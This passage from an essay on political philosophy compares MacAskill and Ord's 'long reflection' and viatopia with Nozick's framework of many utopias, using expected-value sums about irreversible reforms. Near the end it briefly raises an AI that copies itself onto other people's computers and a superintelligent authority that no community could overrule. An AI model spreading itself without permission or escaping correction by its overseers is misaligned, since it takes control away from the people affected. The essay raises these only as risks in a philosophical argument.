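MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and people debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now considers it one possible form of viatopia. Ord described it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three stages, after humanity has made itself safe and before it tries to fulfil its potential.

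The tax and benefits example shows why waiting can be worth a great deal. Suppose failure is permanent, but a year of study would reveal whether the joint reform works. The government would get 10 during that year. It would then get 15 a year for nine years if the reform turned out to work, or keep getting 10 if it didn't. The expected total is:

10 + 9(15p + 10(1 − p)) = 100 + 45p

Acting at once is worth 150p, so it is better than waiting only if p is above about 95 per cent. Even if the study took five years, p would have to be above 80 per cent. A planner facing an irreversible choice can therefore be fairly confident and still do better to wait.

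But the calculation depends on the study giving a correct answer. A year of tests may show whether two computer systems work together, but a century of debate about the good life may produce only a fashionable answer, and nobody can run a test to check whether it is right. Waiting also does more harm if people are suffering, so a long reflection that put off curing malaria would be much harder to defend than one that put off settling other galaxies.

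The reflection would also require everyone to wait. If one country used the time to claim the galaxies for itself, the others would have reflected for nothing. Somebody would therefore have to prevent irreversible actions everywhere, perhaps for centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that this would require a powerful world government, and that people who got used to such a government might never end the reflection. MacAskill's conditions contain the same tension, because keeping many futures possible means preventing people from choosing some of them now, and arrangements that nobody can easily overturn could amount to lock-in.

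By the three tests for utopianism, viatopia has the scope of a utopian plan but not its fixed end-state, and whether it needs a single authority depends on how much it forbids. Popper himself wanted one permanent rule, that people must be able to remove their government. A viatopia with a few permanent rules, such as a ban on claiming other galaxies, would still leave most of life open to change. If it also made its methods of debate permanent, it would need a guardian to decide whether the better arguments were winning, and that guardian would have much of the power Popper feared.

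### Nozick's many utopias

The American philosopher Robert Nozick avoided a single ideal in a different way. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks the reader to describe the one society that would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He thinks there isn't one. His utopia is a framework in which people can found and join whatever communities they like, as long as nobody is forced to join or stay. One community might share all its property, and another might live by strict religious rules.

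Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian: those who want to force everyone into their ideal society, those who want to persuade everyone to join it, and those who only want it to exist for people who choose it. His framework excludes only those who would use force. Popper worried about the same group, but he also distrusted persuaders who were certain they had nothing to learn.

A framework like this offers a way off the low hill without risking everything. Suppose the country in the example consists of ten equal communities, each producing 1 a year. One volunteers to try the joint reform, and the others copy it after a year if it works. Success then produces 145.5 over ten years. Failure produces 90, even if the volunteers can never recover. The experiment is worthwhile when:

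145.5p + 90(1 − p) > 100, so p > 0.18

When the whole country took the risk together, a permanent failure raised the required chance to two thirds. With ten communities it is only about 18 per cent, nearly as low as when the country could undo the failure. Variety can therefore partly substitute for reversibility. The people who suffer from a failure also agreed to take part, which matters because Popper objected to sacrificing one group for another. Their children didn't agree, however, and the approach works only if a community's mistakes don't spread. If the experiment produces an engineered virus or an AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, the other nine communities are at risk too and can't simply learn from the failure.

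Nozick acknowledges that the framework would need a central authority to stop communities from attacking one another, settle disputes between them and protect the right to leave. People can't choose to leave if they have never heard of anywhere else, so to protect this right the authority may have to teach children about other communities against their parents' wishes. A person also needs somewhere to go and the means to get there. If some of the inhabitants were digital minds, as Bostrom imagines, they could leave only with the permission of whoever owned the computers they ran on.

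Advanced AI would make the authority's work harder. To prevent attacks, the authority would need to know what every community was building and be able to defeat any of them. A superintelligence could do this, and its instructions might be as short as "stop attacks and make sure people can leave their communities". But it would have to interpret words such as "attack". For example, it would have to decide whether a community that uses skilled AI persuasion to recruit another's members is attacking that community or inviting people to join. If its decisions could not be appealed, it would be setting limits on every community's way of life.

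Nozick didn't try to design the central authority and thought its form should stay open to improvement. To keep it open, the communities together would have to be able to overrule the authority, even though no single community could resist it. That would be hard to arrange if the authority were an AI that, like a planner with enough robots, no longer needed anyone's soldiers or taxes.
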